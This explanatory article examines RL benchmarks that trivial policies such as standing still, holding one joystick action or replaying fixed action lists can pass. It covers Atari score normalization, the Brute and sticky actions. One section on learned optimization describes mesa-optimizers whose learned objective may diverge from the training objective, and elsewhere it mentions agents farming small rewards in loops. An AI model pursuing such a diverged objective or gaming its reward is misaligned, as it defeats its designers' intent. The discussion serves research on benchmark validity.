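# Reinforcement-learning benchmarks that trivial policies can pass, and what benchmark success shows about learned optimization

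## What is a trivial policy, and why does its success matter?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error how to act to collect a numerical reward. Researchers compare methods on benchmarks, which are sets of scored simulated tasks. In one popular task, run in the physics simulator MuJoCo, a humanoid robot must walk forward as fast as possible without falling. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, pointed out that a humanoid that stands still for 1,000 time steps scores about 5,000, because it earns a constant reward for each time step it has not fallen.

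Other benchmarks have similar weaknesses. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) found that doing nothing beat every learning method they tried in the Atari games Double Dunk, Journey Escape and Tennis, because a player who refuses to play loses no points. People normally treat a high score as evidence that a program has learned its task, and some also take it as evidence that, for example, the program pursues a goal or plans ahead. If a program that does nothing can get the same score, the score alone cannot support either conclusion. The trained program may still be doing more than nothing, since two programs can earn the same score in quite different ways.

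### The basic vocabulary

The environment is the simulated world in which the task takes place. It might consist of a robot's body, the ground and the laws of physics, or of a games console with a game in it. The agent is the program that acts there. *OpenAI Gym* (2016), the paper that introduced a widely used library of environments, describes the interaction as a series of steps. At each step the agent takes an action and receives from the environment an observation (information about the current situation) and a reward (a number).

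A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, usually as a function of what it observes. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode,

return = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H,

where H is the number of steps that the episode lasted. Benchmark scores are usually returns averaged over many episodes, because starting positions and other details vary at random. Mania and colleagues, for example, averaged over 100.

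Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, the documentation page for the current version of the humanoid task, describes the observation as 348 numbers giving the positions and velocities of the body parts, their masses and inertias, and the forces on them. An action consists of 17 numbers, one torque (turning force) for each joint. The reward is a constant for staying up plus a term that grows with forward speed, minus penalties for large actions and hard contacts. By default, the observation leaves out the torso's horizontal position, so the policy receives the robot's speed but not the distance it has covered. Because an observation can be incomplete in this way, theorists distinguish it from the state, which is everything about the simulated world that affects what happens next.

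*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this as a partially observable Markov decision process. The paper describes the maintained successor to OpenAI Gym, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length introduction, calls the standard interface for many environments. An episode begins with a starting state s drawn at random from a distribution μ. The policy π receives an observation o, which depends on s, and produces an action a = π(o). The environment then moves to a new state s′, drawn from a distribution T(s, a), and returns the reward R(s, a, s′) and a new observation, and the cycle repeats. When actions depend on observations, and later observations depend on earlier actions, the policy and environment form a closed loop. Training adjusts the numbers inside the policy to raise its expected return, which is the return averaged over everything random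 in the environment.

Towers and colleagues distinguish two ways an episode can end. It terminates when the state meets some condition, such as success or failure at the task. The humanoid's episode terminates when its torso height leaves the range of 1 to 2 metres. A time limit can also end an episode after a fixed number of steps, whatever the state, which Gymnasium calls truncation. The humanoid's limit is 1,000 steps, or 15 seconds of simulated time.

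Whether an episode terminates or is cut off by a time limit affects what a policy learns. Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a set number of laps. If crossing the finish line terminates the episode, a car loses no reward for driving in a way that would make it crash just beyond the line. If a time limit cuts the race off at the same point, the learning algorithm adds an estimate of the rewards that would have followed, and so favours slower driving that the car could keep up. Time limits also end episodes that an agent could otherwise prolong indefinitely, as it could in Atari Tennis by refusing to serve. Bellemare and colleagues stopped every episode after five minutes of play.

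### Kinds of trivial policy

A trivial policy is one that nobody could say has learned the task. There are several kinds, and they run roughly from the simplest to the most complex:

- No action. The agent leaves the controls alone. On the Atari console this means a centred joystick and no button press, which is one of 18 possible joystick actions. For the humanoid it means zero torque at all 17 joints.
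- One fixed action. The agent holds a single action throughout the episode, say joystick up. Bellemare and colleagues ran every possible fixed action in each game and reported the best. They also tried a variant that takes the fixed action 95% of the time and acts at random otherwise.
- Random actions. At each step the agent draws an action by chance, without regard to what has happened so far.
- A fixed action sequence. The agent works through a list that somebody wrote down beforehand: left for ten steps, then up for thirty, and so on. Engineers call this an open-loop policy, because the action depends on the time step only and never on an observation.
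- Random untrained weights. The policy is a neural network whose weights (the numbers that determine its output) come from a random draw, with no training afterwards. Its actions do depend on what it observes, but no one has selected the way in which they depend on it. *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* (2020) turns such policies into a tool for studying the benchmarks themselves.

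The standing humanoid is not on this list because it has learned to balance, even though the task was to walk. Mania and colleagues mention that it receives a small penalty for the actions that keep it upright, so it is not simply doing nothing.

Linear policies can look as simple as trivial ones, but they are also a different case. A linear policy computes the action a = Mx by multiplying the observation vector x by a matrix M. For the current humanoid, M has 17 rows and 348 columns, or 5,916 numbers. Mania and colleagues began their search with a matrix of zeros, which produces zero torque for every observation and is in effect the no-action policy. The search then ran episodes with small random changes added to and subtracted from M, and moved M towards the changes that brought higher returns. On an older version of the humanoid task, the search took more than 140,000 episodes on average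 to reach a score of 6,000. The resulting policy is simple, but it differs from doing nothing only because the search selected it for its returns.

Selection is a matter of degree. Picking the best of 18 fixed actions is a very small search, and drawing a thousand random networks and reporting the best score is a larger one. That best score measures something different from the score of a single draw, so a trivial policy's score is hard to interpret without knowing how many candidates its author tried.

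Mania and colleagues argue that researchers should establish simple baselines and evaluate them thoroughly before moving to more complicated methods. A baseline policy provides a zero point for judging other policies. Bellemare and colleagues used 37 baseline policies in each game: one random agent, 18 with a fixed action, and 18 with a fixed action plus some randomness. They write that enough of these reference scores can show whether a learning method has achieved anything meaningful.

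### Where easy success comes from

Sometimes the dynamics of the environment, the rules by which one state follows another, lead to the rewarded state without the agent's help. Suppose a ball lies somewhere on the side of a valley, and the agent earns a reward for each step the ball spends at the bottom. The ball rolls down under gravity, so a policy that takes no action gets nearly the maximum return. The outcome the designer wanted does occur, but the policy did not cause it.

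With the humanoid, the agent succeeds easily without producing the outcome the designer wanted, because the reward and termination rules give a large return for something easier than the task. The same can happen in games where an agent can lose points. Bellemare and colleagues observe that an agent in Tennis needs fairly elaborate play to earn any positive reward, but only simple behaviour to avoid negative ones. A return of zero is therefore easy to get but hard to improve on, and most attempts to play properly lower the score at first.

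Scoring conventions only enter once the episodes are over. Raw scores from different games are not comparable, so researchers rescale them, typically as

normalized score = (s − r_min) / (r_max − r_min),

where s is the raw score and r_min and r_max are two reference scores for that game. The result depends on the references as much as on the policy. One of the schemes that Bellemare and colleagues tried takes the worst and best of the competing learning methods as references. In the game Venture, one of their five methods averaged 66 points and the other four averaged zero. The best method therefore had a normalized score of 1.0, the highest possible, although none of the five came anywhere near human play.

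These causes require different fixes. If gravity carries the ball to the bottom, a designer can put barriers in its path. If the humanoid earns its points by standing, the designer has to change the reward or the conditions that end an episode. Neither change would help with the Venture score, which needs better reference points. One benchmark can have several of these problems at once.

### Two meanings of optimization

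People who take a high score as a sign of more than learning often say that the system "optimizes". The word has at least two meanings here, and a system can fit one but not the other in exactly the cases where trivial policies do well.

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines optimization by what a physical system does over time. An optimizing system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set of starting configurations, which Flint calls the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. One of his examples is a ball in a valley. The starting set contains every position in the valley, and the target set contains the ball's resting position (or several, if the valley has more than one low point). If someone pushes the ball while it is rolling, it still ends up at the bottom. Billiard balls on a table are not an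 optimizing system, because nudging one of them changes the final arrangement of the whole table.

Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. Gravity cannot lift the ball over a barrier, but a capable robot can, so the new system copes with more kinds of disturbance. Flint therefore considers it a stronger optimizing system than the valley alone, with a continuous range of cases between the two. The robot also adds new weak points. Cutting a wire can disable it, and flipping one sign in its code may make it carry the ball to the highest point instead.

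Flint applies his definition of optimization to the whole system, which in a benchmark is the policy and the environment together. He holds that in general one cannot single out a part that does the optimizing. He allows the target to be a repeating cycle of states, such as a steady gait, so a walking robot is not ruled out merely because it never comes to rest.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system meets this definition depends on the algorithm it runs, and its outward behaviour does not settle the question. For example, a bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle but runs no search. A human designer did the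 searching earlier, looking through possible tools for one that would hold the water in.

Flint also concludes that the bottle cap doesn't qualify, but for a different reason. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the starting set, and a water molecule that gets outside has no tendency to return. The ball in the valley is an optimizing system by Flint's definition, but it contains no optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define one, because nothing in it searches for anything.

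Hubinger and colleagues count a learning algorithm as an optimizer because it searches through possible weights for those that improve its objective, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return. The policy that training produces may or may not be an optimizer itself. They call the learning algorithm the base optimizer. If the trained network also runs a search, they call it a mesa-optimizer, and the term learned optimization refers to this case. To illustrate what such a network could look like, they cite TreeQN, an agent that searches a tree of predicted future states as part of its computation, though its designers built the search in. The base optimizer and the mesa-optimizer may have different objectives. Similarly, evolution selected humans for the spread of their genes, but humans may still decide not to have children.

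On some tasks, training does not favor an inner search. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a later part of the same work, gives the example of tic-tac-toe, which a few simple rules solve perfectly. It also acknowledges that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, so it is hard to decide whether a given network is one. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called his paper's definition "very mechanistic" and mentioned Flint's as one of the alternatives.

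### Three claims that a high score may seem to support

With these definitions in hand, one can separate three things that people may mean when they point to a high score.

- (a) Training raised the return. The policy scores higher than it did before training, or higher than trivial policies do. Bellemare and colleagues use the word in this sense when they speak of learning as occurring in the games where their learning agents beat the baselines. A comparison of returns is enough to test it.
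- (b) Policy and environment together reach the rewarded outcome despite disturbances. This is Flint's definition, applied to the closed loop. To test it, one has to disturb the system, for example by pushing the robot or starting it from an unusual position, and see whether it recovers.
- (c) The policy itself searches for good actions. This is the definition of Hubinger and colleagues, applied to the trained network, and it concerns the computation that takes place between observation and action.

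Each of these claims can be true when another is false. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley while the agent does nothing satisfies (b), although no training has taken place and no policy is searching. Training may also produce a fixed sequence of actions that works from the usual starting position but fails after a single push, so (a) is true and (b) is false.

A policy could search competently and still miss the rewarded outcome. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and both give the same return in the training mazes. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, an agent that had learned to look for red things would reliably reach the red objects and earn nothing.

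## What do random and fixed-action agents score on Atari, and what does normalization do with those scores?

Bellemare and colleagues ran trivial policies alongside learning agents in 55 Atari games. Their Random agent acts randomly, Const is the best fixed-action agent, and Perturb is the best of the agents that mix a fixed action with some randomness. Picking the best agent gave Const and Perturb the benefit of a small search, which Random did not have.

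The learning agents all used SARSA(λ), a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward will follow each action. They differed in how they turned the screen, or in one case the console's memory, into numbers for the algorithm. Each agent's score is an average over 30 trials, and in each trial the agent trained for 5,000 episodes and then played 500 more without learning. A beginner who had never played an Atari game also played five episodes of some games. The table gives average scores for 13 games, with a dash where the beginner has no score.

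| Game | Random | Const | Perturb | Best learning agent | Human beginner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 288.1 | 650.0 | 337.8 | 987.3 | 620 |
| Seaquest | 107.9 | 160.0 | 451.1 | 664.8 | 156 |
| Boxing | −1.5 | −25.0 | −10.1 | 44.0 | −2 |
| H.E.R.O. | 712.0 | 0.0 | 147.5 | 6,458.8 | 6,087 |
| Zaxxon | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 3,365.1 | 820 |
| Freeway | 0.0 | 21.0 | 22.5 | 19.1 | – |
| Centipede | 2,805.1 | 16,527.0 | 8,937.2 | 8,803.8 | – |
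| Road Runner | 36.2 | 900.0 | 857.9 | 67.7 | – |
| Asteroids | 1,526.7 | 140.0 | 539.9 | 907.3 | – |
| Video Pinball | 20,021.1 | 705.0 | 9,527.9 | 16,871.3 | – |
| Double Dunk | −15.6 | 0.0 | −20.3 | −13.1 | – |
| Journey Escape | −18,201.7 | 0.0 | −10,693.9 | −8,441.0 | – |
| Tennis | −24.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.1 | – |

Learning agents beat the trivial ones in 40 of the 55 games, if we count Skiing, where the best learner and all three trivial agents scored zero. In the other 15 games, Const came first nine times, Perturb four times and Random twice (in Asteroids and Video Pinball).

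Trivial agents also outscored the beginner in some games. In Asterix, the best fixed action scored 650 points and the beginner 620. In Seaquest, Perturb scored nearly three times as much as the beginner, and even Const scored slightly more. The beginner did far better than any trivial agent in H.E.R.O. and Zaxxon, so the problem depends heavily on the game.

In Freeway, the player steers a chicken across ten lanes of traffic and gets a point for each crossing. The random agent's steps up and down mostly cancel out, so it almost never reaches the other side. An agent that always holds the joystick up crosses 21 times in one game, even though cars knock the chicken back. With a little randomness added, it crosses 22.5 times on average.

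Two planning agents did much worse in Freeway, scoring 0.0 and 0.4. They could try out actions in a copy of the game before each move, but probably neither looked far enough ahead to see the chicken get across. In 49 of the 55 games, one of these two agents beat every learning and trivial agent. But in Freeway both lost to an agent that ignored the screen, so a high score there is not evidence that an agent searched for good actions.

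Doing nothing was the best policy in Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape. The learners all scored between −0.2 and −0.1 in Tennis, which suggests that they had learned to do nothing. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) explain in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that in games like Tennis and Pitfall, an agent that explores at random gets far more negative rewards than positive ones, so it learns not to play. Training raised the return in Tennis from about −24 for random play to almost zero, but the resulting policy was close to a trivial one.

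### One formula, three ranges

Scores of 21 in Freeway and 16,527 in Centipede are on scales too different to average directly. Bellemare and colleagues rescale each score with the formula given earlier, z = (s − r_min) / (r_max − r_min). They tried three ways of choosing r_min and r_max, and each fails in some games.

The simplest range runs from zero to the absolute value of the random agent's average score, so each learner's score is divided by that value. In Freeway, the random average is so close to zero that learners' scores of 10 to 20 become normalized scores in the thousands. In Asteroids, where random play did well, the best learner gets only 907.3 / 1,526.7 ≈ 0.59. Adding the same number of points to every score also changes the normalized results. In Boxing, the random agent averages −1.5 and the best learner's normalized score is 44.0 / 1.5 ≈ 29. If every player started with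 100 points, the same play would get a normalized score of only 144.0 / 98.5 ≈ 1.5.

Scores can also be normalized to the range between the lowest and highest scores among all 37 trivial agents, so that any result above 1 means the method beat every one of them. In Freeway, the best learner gets 19.1 / 22.5 ≈ 0.85, which correctly places it below an agent that holds the joystick up. In Zaxxon, the best trivial agent scored only 2 points, so the 3,365.1 points of the best learner, a method called LSH, become a normalized score of almost 1,700. Spread over 55 games, this one result adds about 30 to LSH's average. The paper points out that Zaxxon is the only reason LSH looks dramatically better than its rivals on average.

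Normalizing by the range from the worst to the best competing method turned 66 points in Venture into a perfect 1.0. With only two methods, the normalized scores show only which one won.

The paper discusses adding human scores to the references but points out problems with those too. People often play without trying to get the most points, and they bring knowledge to a game that is hard to build into a general-purpose program.

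### Human-normalized scores

The field settled on human players all the same. In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented DQN (short for deep Q-network), a learning method that used the same network design and settings to play 49 Atari games from the screen image. They compared it with random play and with a professional games tester. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a blog post about the work, gives the formula:

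human-normalized score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random).

Random play therefore scores 0% and the tester 100%. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021), which repeats the DQN experiments on cheaper machines, says the original work counted scores of 75% or more as human-level. DQN reached that mark in 29 of the 49 games.

Subtracting the random score removes the points that an agent can earn by playing randomly. For Krull, for example, *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists reference scores of 1,598.0 for random play and 2,665.5 for the human. Without the subtraction, a random agent would score 60% of the human's level. The subtraction also means that adding a constant to every score doesn't change the result, and it gives games with negative scores a sensible zero point.

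The size of the percentages depends on the denominator, which is the human score minus the random score. Three games show how much this can matter.

Freeway has a random score of 0.0 and a human score of 29.6, so the formula divides the agent's score by 29.6. The best learner of 2012 would get 65%, Const 71% and Perturb 76%. Perturb would therefore just pass the threshold for human-level play, though it never looks at the screen. These scores come from separate experiments, so a difference of a point or two means little, but such a policy is clearly not close to human level in any ordinary sense.

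In Video Pinball, random play is almost as good as the human. A ball in play presumably hits targets and earns points whatever the player intends. The DQN references are 16,257 for random play and 17,298 for the human, a gap of only 1,041 points. DQN scored 42,684, so its result is

100 × (42,684 − 16,257) / 1,041 ≈ 2,539%,

although it had only about two and a half times as many points as the human. With the same references, the Random agent of 2012 would get 362%. It had scored 20,021, more than the professional did three years later. The two experiments differed in their details, but a gap of 1,041 points is too small to absorb such differences.

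Small changes in the references have large effects for the same reason. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists nearly the same random score for Video Pinball, 16,256.9, but a human score about 2% higher, 17,667.9, and DQN's result drops from 2,539% to 1,873%. *Agent57* (2020) lists the same human score but a random score of 0.00, which would give DQN 242%. That is the most believable of the three percentages, but the zero looks like a mistake or a missing value because it is hard to reconcile with other measurements of random play in this game.

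Double Dunk, a basketball game, has negative references. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) gives −18.6 for random play and −15.5 for the human, so the gap is 3.1 points. The paper presents Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, and picks out this game as one of its notable successes, with a rise from 17% to 397%. Working backwards, 397% corresponds to a raw score of about −6.3, so the agent was still losing. An agent that does nothing and scores 0 would get

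100 × (0 + 18.6) / 3.1 = 600%.

Double DQN's percentage could mean that it learned to play better basketball or that it learned to avoid playing for some of the time.

A fixed action often scores more than random play, so subtracting the random score doesn't remove everything an agent can get without learning. In the 2012 results, the best fixed action scored higher than the random agent in 27 of the 55 games and lower in 25, with three ties. On the human-normalized scale, the best fixed action scores about 5% in Asterix, 31% in Battle Zone, 71% in Freeway and 600% in Double Dunk. No single threshold could account for all of these, and an agent that reaches 30% may have learned a good deal in one game and nothing in another.

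### From many games to one number

Researchers usually want one figure for the whole set of games, and the mean is the obvious choice. DQN's mean over 49 games is 241.1%, while its median is 93.5%. A few games account for most of the difference. Besides the 2,539% in Video Pinball, DQN scored 1,707% in Boxing and 1,327% in Breakout, according to *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015). These three games contribute 114 of the mean's 241 percentage points. Without them, the mean would be 136%.

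Boxing also shows how such figures go out of date. The references in use in 2026 are 0.1 for random play and 12.1 for the human. A match ends when one boxer reaches 100 points, so a perfect score now normalizes to 833%. DQN could reach 1,707% only because the human reference was lower at the time.

One doubtful reference score can therefore shift the mean for a whole benchmark. *An Entropy Regularization Free Mechanism for Policy-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) took its random scores from the *Agent57* table, including the zero for Video Pinball. It lists a score of 3,022% in that game for Rainbow, an agent that combines DQN with six later improvements. With a random score of 16,256.9, Rainbow's result would be about 36,700%, which would raise its mean over 57 games by roughly 590 percentage points. For comparison, Toromanoff and colleagues put Rainbow's overall mean at 800%.

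The median is much less sensitive to such outliers, but it discards most of the information in the scores. An agent could drop to zero in almost half of the games without changing its median, as long as those games were already in the lower half.

The interquartile mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. It leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Suppose an agent has normalized scores of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9, 1.2, 4 and 25 in eight games. Its mean is 4.0, although it scores above 1.2 in only two games. Its median is 0.7. Its interquartile mean is the average of 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2, or about 0.73, and would not change if the 25 became 250.

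*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) brought this measure into wide use. It also showed that medians are unreliable when researchers train each agent only a few times. It used Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which an agent gets only 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play, to learn each game. For an algorithm called SPR, the median from 5 training runs differed from the median from 100 runs by 0.03 points. SPR's average advantage over a rival was 0.08 points, so using 5 runs instead of 100 could account for more than a third of it. The paper estimates that reliable comparisons of medians would need roughly 50 to 100 runs, more than is feasible for most projects.

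Bellemare and colleagues had suggested showing the full distribution instead, with a curve of the fraction of games in which a method reaches each normalized score. If the trivial agents' scores set the normalization range, the curve shows the fraction of games in which the method beats all of them. Bellemare and colleagues also compared methods in pairs with a statistical test on the raw scores of each game. This test needs no normalization, but it counts a tiny consistent advantage the same as a huge one.

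None of these summaries corrects the zero point. An interquartile mean excludes the 2,539% in Video Pinball, but it may well keep a 76% in Freeway, and readers can't tell from that score alone that a fixed action produced it.

### Which human?

A normalized score depends on the human reference as much as on the random one. In Seaquest, Perturb scored 451 points, almost three times the 2012 beginner's score. The professional tester scored 42,054.7, and on that scale Perturb reaches about 1%.

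Toromanoff and colleagues argue that the professional's score is also a weak standard. They collected human world records for 58 Atari games and normalized them with the usual formula. The median record was 4,400% and the mean was 99,300%, while they report a median of 200% for Rainbow. An agent can therefore be "superhuman" on the usual scale and still score a small fraction of the human record.

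They propose to put the world record in place of the tester's score:

record-normalized score = 100 × (agent − random) / (record − random).

On this scale, the median of the originally published Rainbow results falls to 4.2%, and Rainbow beats the record in only two games. Games that an agent can play forever are capped at 200% when calculating the mean, so that they cannot dominate it. Nobody has registered a record for Double Dunk, Tennis or Elevator Action, which leaves a gap in the scale. In 2012, doing nothing scored best in the first two of these games.

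World records have their own problem as a reference, because record holders often played for several hours, while researchers usually stop an agent after 5 or 30 minutes. In Atlantis a good agent never dies, so its score grows roughly in proportion to playing time. Rainbow scored 826,660 points in that game, which is 5,030% of the usual human reference. If the researchers had stopped it after 5 minutes instead of 30, the same policy would have scored about 770%. Toromanoff and colleagues recommend no practical limit on episode length, and they stop an episode only if the agent goes five minutes without a reward.

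Even a record score may not measure what people care about in a game. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) warn in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that a score is not necessarily a sign of progress in AI, because in some games an agent can get the most points by collecting small rewards in a loop and ignoring what human players would call the goal.

### Normalization in 2025 and 2026

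By the usual human reference, Atari has been more or less solved since 2020, when *Agent57* reported the first agent to exceed that reference in all 57 games of the standard set. In Asterix, for example, that agent averaged 991,384 points, while the best learning agent of 2012 scored 987. The learning agents in the early comparisons are now only of historical interest, but the scores of the trivial policies remain much more relevant, because an agent that always holds the joystick up cannot be improved.

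The reference scores have barely changed either. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, from July 2026, normalizes with fixed random and human scores for the 26 games of Atari 100k and does not measure them again. It attributes them to the original DQN work, and DeepMind distributes the same values with DQN Zoo, its collection of DQN-type agents. Some of them differ from the earlier tables. The human score for Alien is 7,127.7 here but 6,875.4 in the Double DQN paper, which also attributes its scores to the original DQN work. The difference hardly affects the result in Alien, but a similar discrepancy in Video Pinball lowered DQN's normalized score by more than 600 percentage points.

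Methods for summarizing normalized scores have improved more than the reference scores used to compute them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports interquartile means of human-normalized scores with 95% confidence intervals, because a few unusually good runs can inflate an ordinary mean. It also scores agents on modified versions of the games, averaging the variants of each game first so that a game with many variants does not count for more than the others.

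Researchers still differ in how they produce the raw scores. Machado and colleagues recommended ending an episode only when the game is over, not when the player loses a life, and using sticky actions, which make the game slightly unpredictable. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under these rules, with all 18 joystick actions available, its median score fell from 4.2% to 2.6% of the world record. That drop is almost as large as the improvement from DQN to Rainbow when both train under the same rules.

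*Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) follows the stricter rules in 57 games and averages the last three evaluations of each training run. It notes that many researchers instead pick the best version of an agent from the whole run and re-evaluate it, which tends to give higher scores. Most work with sticky actions still restricts agents to the joystick actions that have an effect in each game, which probably makes the games easier to learn. Two percentages calculated with the same formula and reference scores may therefore come from tests of different difficulty.

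## Can a policy succeed without looking at its observations?

An agent that always holds the joystick up in Freeway follows the simplest kind of open-loop policy. Open-loop policies that vary their actions over time have matched or beaten trained agents in some Atari games, in small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, and in simulated walking and swimming.

### Replaying a good game

An environment is deterministic if the current state and the agent's action determine the next state, so that s₁ = f(s₀, a₀) for some function f. The state after that is s₂ = f(f(s₀, a₀), a₁), and so on. If every episode also begins in the same state s₀, all later states and the return depend only on the list of actions. Replaying the actions from one good episode therefore gives exactly the same score.

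The list of actions works whether the player produced the good episode by watching the screen closely or by luck. In such an environment, some open-loop policy is as good as the best policy that uses observations, because one could run the best policy once and copy out its actions.

Almost all Atari games meet both conditions when researchers run them on a simulated console. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, explain that the original console had no source of randomness, so programmers relied on the player's timing. Their games advanced a pseudorandom number generator once per frame, even during the title screen. Because people take an unpredictable time to start playing, the generator was in a different state each time. A program that starts at the same moment in every episode removes this variation.

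Machado and colleagues describe the Brute, an algorithm that exploits this on purpose. It works as follows:

1. The Brute stores its experience in a tree. The root is the start of the game, and every other node is a history, meaning the complete sequence of actions, screens and rewards up to some point. Each action the agent has tried at a node leads to a further node.
2. At any node, the agent needs to try an action only once. The game is deterministic, so a single sample shows which screen and reward will follow every time.
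3. After each episode, the algorithm goes back through the steps from last to first and updates the value of each action it took, using q(h, a) = r + max q(h′, b). Here h is the history, a the action, r the reward and h′ the history that results, and the maximum is over all actions b at h′. Actions that the agent has never tried count as minus infinity. The value is therefore the number of points still to come on the best continuation found so far.
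4. In the next episode, the agent takes the action with the highest value at every node, which amounts to replaying its best game. Occasionally it takes a random action instead, and it does so less often at nodes it has visited many times. If the random action leads somewhere new, every further action is untried and all values tie, so the agent plays at random from there on. If the new game turns out better than the old one, it becomes the game to replay.

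The Brute can't try every possible sequence of actions. In the experiments, a game lasted up to five minutes and the agent chose among 18 actions every five frames, which makes up to 3,600 choices per game. The number of possible sequences of that length has about 4,500 digits. Machado and colleagues argue that the method still works because most individual actions in Atari games have little effect, so an agent can concentrate on a few promising sequences and leave the details to chance.

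The Brute technically takes in observations, since each history includes the screens. But in a deterministic game the same actions always lead to the same screens, so the screens add no information. After training, the Brute has learned only a list of actions.

Machado and colleagues ran the Brute on five games for 50 million frames each and averaged its scores over the last 100 episodes. It scored 6,909 in Asterix, where DQN scored 3,501, and 1,432 in Space Invaders, where DQN scored 673. They also cite a 2015 evaluation, under a different protocol, in which the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

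In Freeway, however, the Brute scored only 1.1, while DQN scored 32.2. This is probably because the Brute explores with random steps, which almost never get the chicken across the road. A new branch therefore hardly ever earns a point, and the agent has no better game to replay. Much better open-loop policies exist, since holding the joystick up earns 21 crossings, but the Brute's search did not find one.

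### Sticky actions

If an environment is slightly unpredictable, a fixed list of actions no longer leads to a fixed result. Machado and colleagues add this unpredictability with sticky actions. At every frame, the environment has a probability ς = 0.25 of repeating the last action it executed. Otherwise, it executes the action the agent has just chosen.

The disturbance delays each change of action only slightly. If an agent switches to a new action and keeps choosing it, the switch takes effect k frames late with probability ς^k (1 − ς). (The paper's formula swaps the two probabilities.) With ς = 0.25, the switch happens on time in 75% of cases and one frame late in about 19%, and the average delay is a third of a frame, or less than 6 milliseconds. But a whole game has many switches, and a sequence with only 20 has a chance of 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of running exactly on schedule.

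Machado and colleagues trained the Brute again with sticky actions, along with DQN and a version of SARSA(λ) that describes the screen by the relative positions of coloured patches. The table gives their average scores without and with sticky actions.

| Game | Brute, without | Brute, with | SARSA(λ), without | SARSA(λ), with | DQN, without | DQN, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
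| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

With the noise, the Brute lost 96% of its score in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders. DQN lost 11% in Asterix and gained slightly in Space Invaders. The noise also lowered the score of SARSA(λ), an ordinary learner, by nearly a fifth in both games.

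With sticky actions, the Brute plays at about chance level, and its scores in Asterix, Seaquest and Freeway are close to those of the random agent of 2012. This fits how the algorithm works. A delay of one frame changes the screen and therefore the history, so the agent soon reaches a node it has never visited, where it can only act at random. The Brute had 50 million frames to adapt to the noise, but its tree can't represent that two slightly different screens call for the same response.

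Random starting positions leave the agent in full control of its actions, but the rest of the episode is still deterministic. Commonly, the environment waits for a random number of steps before the agent takes over. If there are up to 30 idle steps, there are at most 31 starting states, and an agent could memorize one list of actions for each and use the first screen to pick the right one. Machado and colleagues write that methods like the Brute still perform well under such a rule, and that in Freeway the idle steps have no effect.

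Hausknecht and Stone found that random starts did disrupt a memorizing agent. They took a program that artificial evolution had produced in fully deterministic games and made it start after up to 499 idle frames. Its score changed in 60 of 61 games, all except Pitfall, where it scored zero both times. This is consistent with Machado and colleagues, since the program had evolved from only one starting state and had no chance to memorize the others. Random starts also considerably hurt a second agent, which had evolved with some random actions and depended less on exact timing. Repeating actions at random hurt the memorizing agent badly but the second agent very little, so Hausknecht and Stone preferred this method to random starts.

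Sticky actions, which sometimes repeat the agent's previous action, expose an agent that has memorized a sequence of actions. They don't affect a policy that always takes the same action, such as holding the joystick up in Freeway or doing nothing in Tennis, because repeating the action changes nothing. To detect such a policy, one still has to compare the agent's score with the scores of trivial agents.

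The form of the noise also matters. Machado and colleagues compare sticky actions with a rule that delays each action by a random time. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by jumping off it. With sticky actions, an agent can centre the joystick shortly before landing at the edge, and the old action will probably have stopped by the time it lands. With a random delay, the old action continues until the delay is over, whatever the agent does, so careful play doesn't help. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones also works against memorization, but it can make even a careful agent jump off the pyramid.

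### StarCraft battles by the clock

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, is a popular benchmark for teams of cooperating agents. It has 14 small battles, or maps, from StarCraft II. Each agent controls one soldier or vehicle and sees only what is near it, and the team has to defeat units controlled by the game. Playing well seems to require close attention, for example to concentrate fire on one enemy at a time or to retreat while shooting.

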